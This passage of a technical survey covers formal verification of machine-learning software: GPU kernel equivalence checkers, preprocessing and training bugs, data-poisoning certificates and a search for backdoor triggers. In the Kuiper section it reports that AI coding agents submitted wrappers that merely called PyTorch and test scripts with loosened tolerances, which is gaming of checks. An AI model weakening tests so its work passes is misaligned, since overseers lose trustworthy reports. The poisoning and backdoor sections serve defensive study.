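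Arora and colleagues proved that checking a rule at every rank up to a certain limit, which depends on the rule, is enough to show that it holds for all ranks. TensorRight computes this limit from the rule and passes the finite set of cases to an SMT solver, which treats axis lengths as unbounded integers. Of 175 rules from the simplifier, TensorRight could express 121 and prove 115, almost all in under a second each. The best earlier automatic system could express 18. TensorRight also proved a general version of the padding rule that XLA's developers had avoided.

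TensorRight's proofs are best read as proofs about exact arithmetic, since a rule that regroups a sum no longer holds once results are rounded. They don't depend on any hardware. They cover the rules as restated in TensorRight's own language, so the C++ code that applies the rules in XLA remains in the trusted base.

### Training plans for many devices

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so training software splits their tensors across many devices and inserts steps that exchange partial results. A mistake in this process can cause the software to train a different model from the one the developers wrote. TrainVerify, which Lu, Miao and colleagues published in 2025, takes the single-device model as the specification and proves that the distributed plan is mathematically equivalent to it. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), TrainVerify handles very large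 models by verifying the plan in stages and reducing tensor shapes.

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) reports that checking computational graphs still takes days for Llama-3.1-405B. The paper presents a faster tool, Scalify, which treats a tensor spread over several devices as one object instead of reasoning about its elements. Scalify checked graphs of Llama-3 and Mixtral for 32 accelerator cores within a few minutes on an ordinary six-core processor. Those graphs were for running the models rather than training them, so the time isn't directly comparable with the days reported for Llama-3.1-405B.

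A proof that a training plan is equivalent over the reals shows that it carries out the intended computation, but it doesn't fix the order of floating-point additions, so it doesn't determine the final weights. *AutoParallel* (2026) compares two 1,000-step training runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 32 GPUs with the same starting weights and data. One run used a plan generated by the paper's tool, and the other used an existing trainer. Their training losses differed by an average of 0.80% over the last 100 steps. Changing only the existing trainer's layout produced a difference of 0.82%.

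### Comparing two GPU kernels

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2026) presents Volta, a tool that tries to prove that an optimised kernel computes the same function as a simple reference kernel. Volta reads PTX, the lowest-level Nvidia code with public documentation, so it works the same way whether a person, a compiler or a language model wrote the kernel.

Volta runs each kernel with symbols in place of input numbers. It runs one thread until it reaches a barrier, then the next, and records which memory cells each thread reads and writes. If two threads touch the same cell without a barrier between them and at least one of them writes, Volta reports a race. Otherwise, the order in which it ran the threads does not affect the result. Driscoll and colleagues checked the central lemma behind this claim in the proof assistant Agda. Each symbolic run produces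 one formula for each output number, and the remaining step is to check whether the two kernels' formulas are equal.

Softmax shows why that question can be hard. For two scores, a simple kernel computes

y1 = e^x1 / (e^x1 + e^x2).

FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, subtracts the larger score M first:

y1 = e^(x1 − M) / (e^(x1 − M) + e^(x2 − M)).

Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the second formula by e^M gives the first. With hundreds of scores, the optimised kernel updates M as it goes and rescales its running total each time, so the formulas become very long. The general-purpose solver Z3 failed on single output elements of the full FlashAttention kernels. Volta multiplies out the fractions and collects terms of the form p·e^h, where p and h are polynomials. Driscoll and colleagues proved that a sum of such terms with truly different exponents is zero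 only if every p is zero, so comparing coefficients is enough to decide whether two formulas are equal.

| Kernel | Written by | Work of one thread block | Lines of PTX | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Tutorial author | 128 numbers | 75 | under 0.01 s |
| Matrix product | Tutorial author | 64 × 64 results, each a sum of 4,096 products | 307 | 128 s |
| FlashAttention-2 | Human experts | 16 queries against 512 keys | 2,048 | 158 s |
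| Convolution | Language model | 128 × 128 results | 1,312 | 46 s |
| Matrix product | Claude Code | 32 × 32 results, each a sum of 4,096 products | 771 | 42 s |

Volta also rejected the last three versions of the kernel in a well-known Nvidia tutorial on fast sums, because they relied on the threads of a warp running in lockstep without a barrier. Nvidia's hardware and software no longer guarantee this.

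Volta requires that tensor sizes, thread counts, memory addresses and branches don't depend on the data. Most heavy kernels meet this condition, but top-k selection, which mixture-of-experts models use to choose their experts, does not. Volta also compares only the first thread block of each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way.

Volta's largest assumption is that numbers are reals, so in its model even a conversion from 32 to 16 bits leaves a number unchanged. Over the reals, the simple softmax kernel and FlashAttention are identical, but their results can differ in 32-bit arithmetic. If both scores are 100, e^100 overflows to infinity, and the simple kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value, while FlashAttention returns the correct 0.5. Replacing the simple kernel with FlashAttention fixes this error, but the same proof would also justify the reverse replacement,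 which would introduce it.

Driscoll and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that nearly every GPU optimisation reorders arithmetic, so a checker that was strict about rounding would reject most good kernels. They also consider worst-case rounding bounds uninformative, because contrived inputs make them huge. That seems too pessimistic when the inputs are known to lie in a small region, as in a robustness proof. With Murray's bounds, for example, the MNIST and Fashion MNIST networks lost few certificates, though the CIFAR-10 network lost many.

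### Kernels that copy and compute at the same time

The newest GPUs have separate units that copy data and multiply matrices while the threads keep running. In a typical kernel, one warp starts copying the next tiles while another starts multiplying the current ones. Unlike Volta, *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) handles kernels written in this style.

The synchronisation is easy to get wrong. Nvidia's barriers for such kernels count the bytes still to arrive and open when the count reaches zero. Suppose a warp adds tile A's bytes to the count, starts copying A, and only then adds tile B's bytes. If A arrives before B's bytes are added, the count drops to zero, the barrier opens early, and the GPU multiplies A by whatever was already in B's buffer. The error doesn't occur if A arrives after B's bytes are added.

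SentryWard simulates the kernel once, records which updates belong to each round of each barrier, and checks four conditions on the resulting graph of events. Wu and colleagues proved that these conditions hold exactly when every possible schedule is free of barrier errors and groups the updates in the same way, so a single simulated run is enough. Next, SentryWard requires every pair of conflicting memory accesses to have a fixed order, and every access to temporary memory to finish before the kernel releases that memory. After these checks pass, it derives formulas for the outputs and compares them with a PyTorch reference.

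They ran it on 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, including CUTLASS, FlashAttention, PyTorch and vLLM. It verified 105, in a median time of 14.9 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible synchronisation or memory errors. It could not handle 17 whose control flow depends on the data, and one exceeded its budget. The other two computed something different from their references on some permitted inputs.

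A kernel in FlashMLA, an attention library, passed all 1,534 of its tests even though it reused a buffer without waiting for other warps to finish reading it. When Wu and colleagues inserted a short delay before the last read, 637 of the same tests gave wrong outputs. With an extra barrier, all of them passed again despite the delay. The developers confirmed and fixed the bug, and the developers of CUTLASS, FlashInfer and vLLM did the same for other findings.

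The 64 flags represent fewer than 64 separate bugs. Ten come from variants of one FlashAttention kernel that share the same problem. One CUTLASS kernel lacks a wait that the current Nvidia compiler inserts automatically, so the kernel works now but isn't guaranteed to after a compiler update.

Like Volta, SentryWard treats numbers as reals and checks one fixed set of tensor shapes at a time. It scales better because it represents threads that do the same thing with a single template. Making a matrix product eight times wider changed the checking time by less than 10%. SentryWard also assumes that a write becomes visible to all threads and units as soon as it happens. GPUs do not guarantee this, so programmers have to add instructions called fences where visibility matters, and SentryWard would not detect a missing one.

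### From the compiler to an accelerator

Some chips offer a whole network layer as one hardware operation. To use it, the compiler replaces part of the graph with a few commands that configure and start the chip. Gaonkar and colleagues use a framework called Bolt to check this replacement against a formal model of the hardware.

On FlexASR, an accelerator for speech recognition, a linear layer takes one loop of configuration commands, but the hardware model has 28 loops, nested up to seven deep, most of which move data. The user first rewrites the compiler's version until its loops line up with the hardware's, which took 29 steps for this layer. The user then specifies how each tensor is laid out in the chip's memory, and an SMT solver checks that the two versions agree through every loop.

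| Operation | Loops in the combined program | Time at reduced size | Time at real hardware size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexASR pooling, three kinds | 4 | 1 s (one kind tried) | 5 to 7 min each |
| FlexASR linear layer | 29 | 5.1 h | no result in 6 h |
| HLSCNN convolution | 12 | 7 min | none; a smaller size already timed out |
| HLSCNN convolution added to earlier results | 12 | 4 s | 5.7 h |

The compiler's side of the comparison declares its tensors as real numbers, and the solver's formulas contain integers, bit patterns and arrays but no floating-point arithmetic. A proof therefore mainly shows that the chip combines the right numbers and puts the results in the right places, and it applies to the chip only if the hardware model matches it. This is still the only work described here that goes below the instructions sent to the hardware. It needed accelerators whose makers or users had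 published a formal model, and Gaonkar and colleagues knew of three.

### Why tests of AI-written kernels fall short

Language models now write many GPU kernels, and *KernelBench* (2025) is the usual benchmark for measuring how well they do it. It has 250 tasks, each with a PyTorch program for the model to replace with a faster version. Its tests compare the two programs' outputs on random inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an audit of three generated kernels for each of the 100 single-operation tasks (Level 1), which found that the tests overstated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

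Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found errors in both directions. The softmax task uses one matrix with 393,216 columns of numbers between 0 and 1. Each exponential is at least 1 and at most e, so no output can exceed

e / 393,216 ≈ 0.000007.

The test allows an error of 0.0001. A kernel that writes zeros everywhere passes, and so did one that omitted a necessary barrier, one that skipped half the outputs, and one that stored every result one position too far to the right.

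A textbook matrix multiplication failed a task in which each result is a very long sum. Its results differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5, only because it added the products from left to right. Kahan summation, which tracks and corrects for rounding error, reduced the difference to about 0.03.

Better tests would catch the softmax errors, but they would miss a kernel that misbehaves only on one secret input. Martínez and Sorensen consider such a kernel trivial to write.

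### Kernels written with their proofs

*Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026) presents a language of the same name, built inside the proof-oriented language F*. The programmer states what each thread in a kernel owns. In a matrix product C = A × B, every thread may read A and B, but each owns a single cell of C and only it may write there. The specification requires that cell to end up holding the product of the corresponding row of A and column of B. The programmer also supplies a loop invariant, a statement that remains true after each step, here that the running total equals the sum of the products so far. Further proofs combine the statements about single threads into one about the whole matrix. The checker rejects code that could write to another thread's cell. Kuiper then translates the program into CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU code, and its best matrix products are competitive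 with cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed library.

Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, write Kuiper kernels for all 100 KernelBench Level 1 tasks. An agent first wrote a kernel that passed the benchmark's tests, then added the specification and proof, using the checker's error messages to fix failures. All 100 finished kernels have proofs and pass the tests. Once an agent had built a general component, such as one for sums over a sliding window, related tasks took only 60 to 150 lines each.

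The agents needed supervision because early on they submitted wrappers that just called PyTorch, and test scripts with looser tolerances. In F*, the command "admit" makes the checker accept a step without proof, so every kernel had to pass a text search for such commands and then a human review. A few technical lemmas in Kuiper itself remain admitted, and small pieces of unverified code connect the kernels to PyTorch. The kernels are also slower than hand-tuned ones.

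The proofs differ in how tightly they constrain numerical results. For simple operations such as ReLU or taking a maximum, the specification fixes the exact floating-point result. The number of such tasks is given as 14 in the study's text but 22 in its appendix. For the rest, including every matrix product, convolution and softmax, the specification requires only that the result approximate the correct real number, with no bound on the error. The left-to-right product that was off by 53.5 satisfies the same specification as the Kahan version. Such a proof shows that a kernel computes the right function, but it provides no ε for the deployment contract.

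CUDA has no official mathematical definition, so Kuiper's model of the GPU is its developers' best reading of the documentation. The trusted base includes this model, F*, its SMT solver, the translation to CUDA and Nvidia's compiler. That is a lot of software, but every kernel shares it, so a bug found in it can be fixed once for all of them. The proofs don't rule out deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever.

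### Bit-identical results

Other researchers study whether two kernels, or two runs, give exactly the same bits, without specifying what a kernel should compute. This became pressing because language models can answer the same prompt differently depending on who else is using the server.

A server processes several requests together as a batch, with one or more matrix rows per request. A small batch would leave much of the GPU idle, so the library may use a method called split-K, which cuts each long sum into pieces, gives them to different thread blocks and adds the partial totals at the end. A larger batch keeps the GPU busy with one block computing each sum in full. The order of addition for the same request can therefore depend on the batch size. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format, where changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or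 the GPU generation shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points and answer length by thousands of tokens.

The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A request then produces the same bits whether it is processed alone or batched with others, a property called batch invariance. One set of rewritten kernels achieved this but made matrix multiplication about 20% slower. DeepSeek-V4's developers went further and made both training and inference bit-identical. They replaced cuBLAS with their own library, avoided split-K wherever they could, and stopped threads from adding to a shared total in whatever order they arrived.

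Yang and colleagues describe the order of additions as a tree. For four numbers, adding from left to right gives ((a + b) + c) + d, and a balanced tree gives (a + b) + (c + d). On a GPU, each thread first adds the values in its own registers, then the threads of a warp combine their totals, and then the warps combine theirs through shared memory. Changing the number of threads or the size of a tile can alter the tree at any of these levels. Swapping the two sides of an addition doesn't change the result, since a + b and b + a round to the same number.

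A modified compiler for Triton, a popular language for GPU kernels, can force kernels to add numbers in a balanced tree. This need not be slow, because a balanced tree over 1,024 numbers has ten additions in a row, compared with 1,023 from left to right. In tests on two Nvidia GPUs, 19 of 27 kernels came within 10% of the speed of the unrestricted version, and five of these were faster.

They also wrote a checker that compares the assembly code of two compiled kernels, for Nvidia or AMD chips, to determine whether they always return identical bits. It is sound but incomplete, so it may fail to confirm that two kernels agree. It is mainly useful in auto-tuning, where it can restrict the search for the fastest version of a kernel to versions that agree bit for bit. Yang and colleagues also worked out the order that cuBLAS uses from experiments alone, and built Triton kernels that reproduce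 its results exactly on three GPU models, except in one case where they found a logical bug in cuBLAS.

This is the only work in this section that deals with rounding exactly, which it does by comparing kernels with each other. Two kernels with the same bug would still match bit for bit, so the check complements an equivalence proof over the reals but can't replace it. For network verification, kernels with an enforced order could help build the deterministic environments that Szász and colleagues proposed.

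The result still depends on hardware that nobody outside the vendor can inspect. Yang and colleagues assume that a tensor core, the GPU's matrix-multiplication unit, adds a small group of products exactly and rounds once. This assumption agrees with all their measurements, but the behavior isn't documented. The checker also reads the code before the vendor's assembler processes it, and the assembler may reorder additions. In some cases the graphics driver runs that assembler when the program loads, so a driver update can change the bits of the result even if the program doesn't change.

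## Evidence on data pipelines, preprocessing and training code

Compiler and kernel proofs start from a finished computation graph. The scripts that produce the graph and the code that feeds it inputs are mostly ordinary programs, and developers rarely write specifications for them. Most evidence about this code therefore comes from counting the bugs people have found in it.

### What studies of real bugs found

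*A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) examined 415 bugs from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 555 from code fixes on GitHub. In the Stack Overflow sample, 26% were data bugs, in which the input had the wrong format or needed cleaning before it reached the model. By stage of work, 32% of the bugs arose in data preparation, 27% in training and 23% in the choice of model.

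For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues read 1,059 items from the same two sites, but only 149 described a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 developers added 226. The most common of these 375 faults was a missing preprocessing step, with 33 cases. Wrong tensor shapes accounted for 26 and incorrect preprocessing for 17.

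Later studies looked at other parts of the software. *Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?* (Wang, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) labels 746 crashes in notebooks, documents that mix code with its results. Of these crashes, 33.0% happened during data preparation. Mismatched tensor shapes caused 5.5%, and data values that a library could not accept caused 3.5%. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) lists configuration errors among the most common causes of bugs in frameworks that train and run large language models across many processors. Of 603 bugs in the compilers TVM, Glow and nGraph, nearly 20% involved types, especially the types of tensors. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) analyses 123 bugs in the part of a compiler that reads the model. Tests based on that analysis exposed 23 new bugs, 15 of which developers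 have confirmed.

These shares depend heavily on where the researchers looked. The table gives the share of data bugs that Islam and colleagues found for each library.

| Library | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Caffe | 9% | 49% |
| Keras | 24% | 8% |
| TensorFlow | 30% | 0% |
| Theano | 35% | 17% |
| Torch | 36% | 15% |

They still concluded that the two sources follow a similar pattern, because a statistical test found no significant difference for most types of bug. With only five libraries, such a test can miss very large differences. Frequent answerers on Stack Overflow told Humbatova and colleagues that the site's questions don't fully represent the problems of real projects, and one called the two "two worlds, completely different worlds".

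None of these studies measures how often a deployed system has a bug, because none counted the code that worked. They also over-represent bugs that people notice. About two thirds of the Stack Overflow bugs crashed the program, whereas an error that only makes a model slightly worse may never be reported. In a separate survey of 21 developers, 86% had encountered problems with preprocessing training data, and 95% with the training data itself. Of those who had encountered problems with the data, 78% said fixing them took a lot of effort. Nobody said this about wrong tensor shapes, which are also much easier to specify formally.

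### A correct proof applied to the wrong inputs

The small example network shows how a preprocessing error gets past a proof. Suppose its two inputs come from sensors with readings s1 and s2 between 0 and 255. The training code divides each reading by 255, so x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and the solver proves y > 0 on that square. The programmer who writes the deployed version follows another common convention and scales the readings to the range from −1 to 1:

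x = s/127.5 − 1.

For the readings s1 = 255 and s2 = 0, the training code gives x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the output is y = 0.5. The deployed code gives x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, so

h1 = ReLU(1 − (−1)) = 2
h2 = ReLU(1 − 1 − 1) = 0
y = 1.5 − 2 − 0 = −0.5.

The property fails, although the solver made no mistake and the weights are the ones it analysed. Three quarters of the new square lies outside the region the proof covers. The output is zero or negative only in a triangle at the corner (1, −1), which takes up 1/32 of the new square. If the inputs were spread evenly, 20 random tests would miss the triangle about 53% of the time.

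A contract on the preprocessing code would have caught the error:

for all s1, s2 between 0 and 255: 0 ≤ pre(s)₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ pre(s)₂ ≤ 1.

Interval arithmetic is enough to check it. The exact range of s/127.5 − 1 is −1 to 1, so the check fails, and a reading of 0 is a counterexample.

A range contract is enough for y > 0 but not for every property of the whole system. If the deployed code swapped the two sensors, both values would still lie between 0 and 1. The network's output would stay positive, but it could lead to the wrong action. To exclude this, the contract has to relate each output to the right reading, for example

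|pre(s)ᵢ − sᵢ/255| ≤ η for i = 1, 2,

where η allows for rounding. One developer told Humbatova and colleagues about a similar error, in which images arrived with the colour channels on the wrong axis. The program ran anyway, and the developer still didn't understand how.

When nobody can prove the preprocessing code correct, the program can check the input range just before calling the network. A guard that rejects x when x < 0 or x > 1 lets through NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point value for results such as zero divided by zero, because every ordering comparison with NaN is false. A guard that accepts x only when 0 ≤ x and x ≤ 1 stops it. The action contract must also specify what the system does after the guard rejects an input.

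### Verifying the preprocessing together with the network

Another remedy is to make preprocessing part of the graph that the solver analyses. Scaling is easy to include because it is linear apart from a constant. With the deployed scaling, the inputs to the two ReLUs become

z1 = (s1 − s2)/127.5
z2 = (s1 + s2)/127.5 − 3.

The verifier now takes the raw readings as its inputs, with bounds of 0 and 255, and can return s1 = 255, s2 = 0 as a counterexample. Resizing an image to a fixed size by averaging neighbouring pixels is also linear, so it can become an extra layer in the same way. The query allows fractional readings that no sensor produces, which may cause a false alarm but can't make the verifier miss a real failure.

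This works only if the deployed program runs the same combined graph. If the exported file contains the scaling step and the application also scales its inputs, the inputs are scaled twice and the values are wrong again. Some steps are also hard to express in the operations that verifiers support. Decoding a compressed image involves many branches and table lookups, and splitting a sentence into tokens can't be usefully described in terms of small numerical changes. A separate contract is more practical for such steps.

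### Static analysis of data-science scripts

Static analysis examines a program without running it, so it can find errors in training scripts that may otherwise appear only after hours of computation, if at all.

*Are We Lost in the Woods?* (Meijer, Ohl and colleagues, 2026) presents dille, an analyser for scripts that train random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. One of its contracts requires training and test data to go through the same preprocessing. Dille first builds a graph of the script that shows how each step's output feeds into later steps. For each prediction call, it finds the call that trained the model and traces the inputs of both calls back to their source files. Both paths must contain the same kinds of steps, and the test path must reuse every encoder fitted to the training data instead of fitting a new one.

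Suppose a column records damage as "major", "minor" or "none", and the encoder assigns these the numbers 0, 1 and 2. If the test file contains no major damage and the script fits a new encoder to it, "minor" becomes 0 and "none" becomes 1. The model then treats every minor case as major, and no error message appears.

Dille reported 472 violations of this contract in 7,235 public scripts. Some are false alarms. Two reviewers reached a verdict on eight reports about pipeline structure, and six of those were correct. The contract compares steps within one script, so it can't detect a scaling error that both paths share, or a difference between the script and a separate program that prepares inputs in the deployed system.

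Data leakage is a related problem, in which information from the test data influences training. For example, suppose the training values are 2 and 4 and the test value is 12. A script that subtracts the mean of all three, which is 6, passes −4 and −2 to the training routine, and both numbers depend on the test value. If the script had separated the data first and used the mean of the training values, which is 3, it would have passed −1 and 1. Leakage can make the measured accuracy too high without making the program crash.

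Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban (2022), in *An Abstract Interpretation-Based Data Leakage Static Analysis*, detect data leakage by tracking where data comes from. For every variable, such an analysis keeps a set of input rows that the variable's value may depend on. Selecting rows makes the set smaller. Normalising a column makes every result depend on all the rows in it. When the script trains and tests a model, the sets for the training and test data must not overlap. If the script normalises first and splits afterwards, both sets contain every row, so the analysis raises an alarm. Drobnjaković et al. derived the analysis from a formal semantics and proved it sound, then tried it on more than 2,000 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The proof covers only the operations that the semantics models, and real notebooks call many other library functions.

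Urban and Müller (2018), in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*, look for data that a program reads but never uses. An input is unused if changing it alone can never change the result. Suppose a script should average four columns, but a copying mistake makes it add the third column twice and leave out the fourth. The analysis starts at the result and works backwards, marking each variable that may affect it, including variables that decide which branch runs. It may mark too many variables, but any it leaves unmarked cannot affect the result. Here it would report the fourth column as unused. It would not detect that the third is counted twice, because that would require the correct formula as a specification.

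### Shapes and schemas

A shape checker applies rules such as the one for matrix products, where an m × k matrix times a k × n matrix gives an m × n matrix and any other combination is an error. In languages with expressive types, including Lean and Agda, a tensor's type can include its shape, so a program with mismatched shapes does not compile.

However, some shape errors are legal operations. Many libraries automatically stretch one tensor to match another's shape, which they call broadcasting. Suppose a model's predictions form a column with two entries, 1 and 2, while the correct answers form a plain list, 1 and 2. Every prediction is right, so the average squared error should be 0. But broadcasting compares each prediction with each answer, which gives differences of 0, −1, 1 and 0 and an average squared error of 0.5. Training on this loss pushes every prediction towards the average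 answer, 1.5. A checker that follows the library's own rules accepts this program, but requiring the predictions and answers to have equal shapes would catch the error.

A schema serves a similar purpose for tables by listing the columns, their types and their permitted values, such as an age between 0 and 120. Meijer and colleagues describe earlier tools that check access to columns against a schema, and a type system that loads the dataset to find missing and duplicate entries. A schema can catch an age of 430, but not a 34-year-old recorded as 43.

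### Silent errors during training

A script with correct data and shapes can still train the wrong model. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 88 training errors that did not cause a crash and whose causes were known. User code and frameworks each accounted for 32% of the errors, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. In one case, the script enlarged images to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels instead of the intended 224 × 224. The loss and accuracy kept changing, so the main visible symptom was slow training.

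A more expensive bug affected the 2022 training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 graphics processors. Several processors each held a copy of some small layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. The bug limited the size of updates on only one of these processors, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating something else.

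Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to catch such errors during training. It infers rules, such as "these copies have equal weights", from working programs and then checks whether new runs follow them. It detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool that detected 11 known silent bugs and three new ones in distributed training. A run-time check can only report errors that occur in that run and break one of its rules. Proofs that a distributed training plan matches the single-device model address part of the same problem before training starts.

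Bugs can also occur in the model's own code. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a set of automatic tests for PyTorch models, reports one in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used library timm. The model cuts each image into windows and gives every window a summary of the whole image. For two images with two windows each, the summaries should appear in the order first, first, second, second. The code produced first, second, first, second, so some windows received the summary of the wrong image. In a batch of four images, this changed the output scores by up to 0.01, compared with an average score size of 0.21.

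This bug has no effect when the program processes a single image, because there is only one summary to assign. A robustness verifier usually analyses one image at a time, so it would miss the bug. Its proof would cover the deployed network only if that network also processed images one at a time. The deployment contract should specify the batch size for this reason as well as for rounding.

Developers are often advised to check that a model can memorise one small batch of data. In the evaluation of *torchtest2*, this check caught only six of 20 typical silent bugs, while the tool's own tests caught all 20. The tool's author also wrote the bugs, which favours the tool, but it is plausible that the memorisation check is weak, because a model that ignores part of its input can still memorise a few examples.

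### Proving that training code follows its algorithm

Training works by gradient descent. The program computes how the loss would change with each weight, a list of slopes called the gradient, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A sign error in this calculation is hard to see. In the example network, let w be the weight on x2 in the first hidden unit, so that

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x1 − w·x2) − h2,

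with w = 1 in the finished network. At x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.6 the unit is active, and the slope of y with respect to w is x2, or 0.6. A routine that loses a minus sign returns −0.6 and moves w the wrong way. The other weights still move correctly, so the loss may fall all the same.

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) ruled out such errors for a complete training system in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*. Their system, Certigrad, is written in Lean, and its theorem covers models that make random choices during training. The computed gradient ĝ then varies from run to run, so the specification is about its average:

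E[ĝ(w)] = ∇E[L(w)].

Here L is the loss, w is the set of all the weights, and E is the average over the random choices. An estimate with this property is called unbiased. The theorem holds for any model that satisfies certain mathematical conditions, for example that the necessary derivatives exist. They used Certigrad to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate images, and found Certigrad's performance comparable to TensorFlow's.

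Certigrad's proof treats numbers as reals, but the running program uses floating point and an unverified library for matrix arithmetic. Most network verifiers have the same gap between theory and execution. Machine-checked gradients have since become part of larger frameworks, including TorchLean, which has its own proof of automatic differentiation.

An unbiased gradient also doesn't guarantee a good network. Gradient descent may settle on poor weights, or the chosen network may be too small for the task. If someone swaps the labels "safe" and "unsafe" in the dataset, a fully verified trainer will still train the network on the swapped labels. Urban describes the training stage as having "no predictability and traceability", and a proof about each step removes only part of that uncertainty.

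### Guarantees when some training records are corrupt

Other proofs concern the learner as a function from datasets to classifiers. In a poisoning attack, someone inserts or changes training records in order to control what the model does later. Write L(D) for the classifier that training produces from the dataset D. A certificate for the input x and a limit r states that

for every D′ that differs from D by at most r inserted or deleted records: L(D′)(x) = L(D)(x).

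Trying every D′ is impossible even for small datasets. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to delete ten of 1,000 records, and infinitely many ways to insert new ones.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid the search by changing how the model learns. They divide the records into separate groups, using a fixed function of each record's content, and train one classifier per group. The final prediction is the majority vote. An inserted or deleted record affects only one group and so can change only one vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. The prediction is therefore safe if

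(votes for the winner) − (votes for the runner-up) > 2r.

With 50 classifiers and a vote of 38 to 12, the lead is 26, so the prediction survives any 12 insertions or deletions. Changing an existing record counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the prediction survives any six such changes.

Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted records for handwritten digits, and against nine for CIFAR-10. Each classifier is trained on only a small part of the data, which lowers accuracy, especially on harder tasks. The guarantee also requires that training on an unchanged group always gives the same classifier, which is true only if the developer makes training fully reproducible.

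*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) instead analyses an existing learner. Its method runs the training algorithm once on an abstract description of all possible datasets, much as bound propagation runs a network on a whole box of inputs. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to neural networks by computing a range for every weight throughout training.

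These ranges grow because uncertainty from each training step carries into the next. Suppose each of 100 records contributes a slope between −1 and 1, and an attacker may replace two of them. The average slope can then shift by at most 2 × 2/100 = 0.04. With a step size of 0.1, the weight shifts by at most 0.004. In the next step, the slopes of the other 98 records also become uncertain, because they depend on the weights. Over thousands of steps, the bounds can become too loose to prove anything.

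All these certificates show that a prediction would have stayed the same. Whether it was correct in the first place is a separate matter.

### Searching for a trigger in the finished network

A buyer who receives only a trained network can't analyse its training. Sun, Usman and colleagues, in *VPN*, look for signs of poisoning in the network itself. They consider triggers that consist of fixed pixel values at a fixed position, such as a white square in one corner. Let T be a finite set of test images that the network classifies correctly, and let p(x) be the image x with the trigger added. The network counts as poisoned if some trigger p and some target label satisfy

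f(p(x)) = target for all but at most k images x in T.

The algorithm takes one image and goes through every label and every position for a trigger of a given size. For each combination, it uses a network verifier such as Marabou to search for pixel values that produce that label. If the verifier finds some, the algorithm tests the same trigger on the rest of T. If the trigger fails on more than k images, the algorithm excludes these pixel values and runs the verifier again. A 24 × 24 pixel image has 484 positions for a 3 × 3 trigger, so with ten labels the algorithm makes at least 4,840 queries if no trigger works on the image.

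A successful trigger can miss at most k images, so it must work on at least one of any k + 1. If there are k + 1 images on which no trigger works, the network is therefore free of poisoning as defined. This conclusion covers only the chosen trigger size and the images in T. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of backdoor, such as one that depends on the graphics processor.

When the search for one combination reaches its time limit, the published algorithm returns the same answer as when it has proved that no trigger exists. A report of "model poisoning free" is therefore a proof only if no search timed out. Timeouts could be common, because each failed attempt excludes only one exact combination of pixel values.

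In the reported experiments, the method found triggers in networks that Sun and colleagues had poisoned themselves. On two small networks for handwritten digits, they accepted any trigger that worked on at least one of 16 images. The triggers they found worked on about 95% or more of the images for the network they came from, and on 39.9% to 81.1% of images for two larger networks trained on the same poisoned data. For traffic signs, the verifier took 5,108 seconds to find a trigger that made the smaller network classify more than 30% of the test images as "turn right". These attacks are useful, and anyone can confirm a trigger by running the network, but they do not show that the method can prove that a network of practical size is free of triggers.

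### Proving how well a network will do on new data

Generalisation bounds come closest to a proof that training produced a good network. They use the error on known examples to put an upper limit on the true error, the share of future inputs that the network will get wrong. *Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) proved such bounds in Rocq, then called Coq, and applied them to networks trained in TensorFlow to recognise handwritten characters.

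The standard bound has a short derivation. For one fixed network and m independent examples, the probability that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²). Training chooses a network after seeing the examples, so the bound has to hold for every network it could have chosen. If there are N of them, the probability that any one exceeds its measured error by more than ε is at most N·exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

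true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

The example network has nine weights and constants. If each has 8 bits, N is 2⁷², and with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01 the extra term is about 2.1 percentage points. With 10,000 weights it would be 68 points, which would make the bound almost useless. A separate test set avoids the problem because the network is fixed before testing begins, so N is 1. With 10,000 test images, the extra term is 1.5 points, however large the network is.

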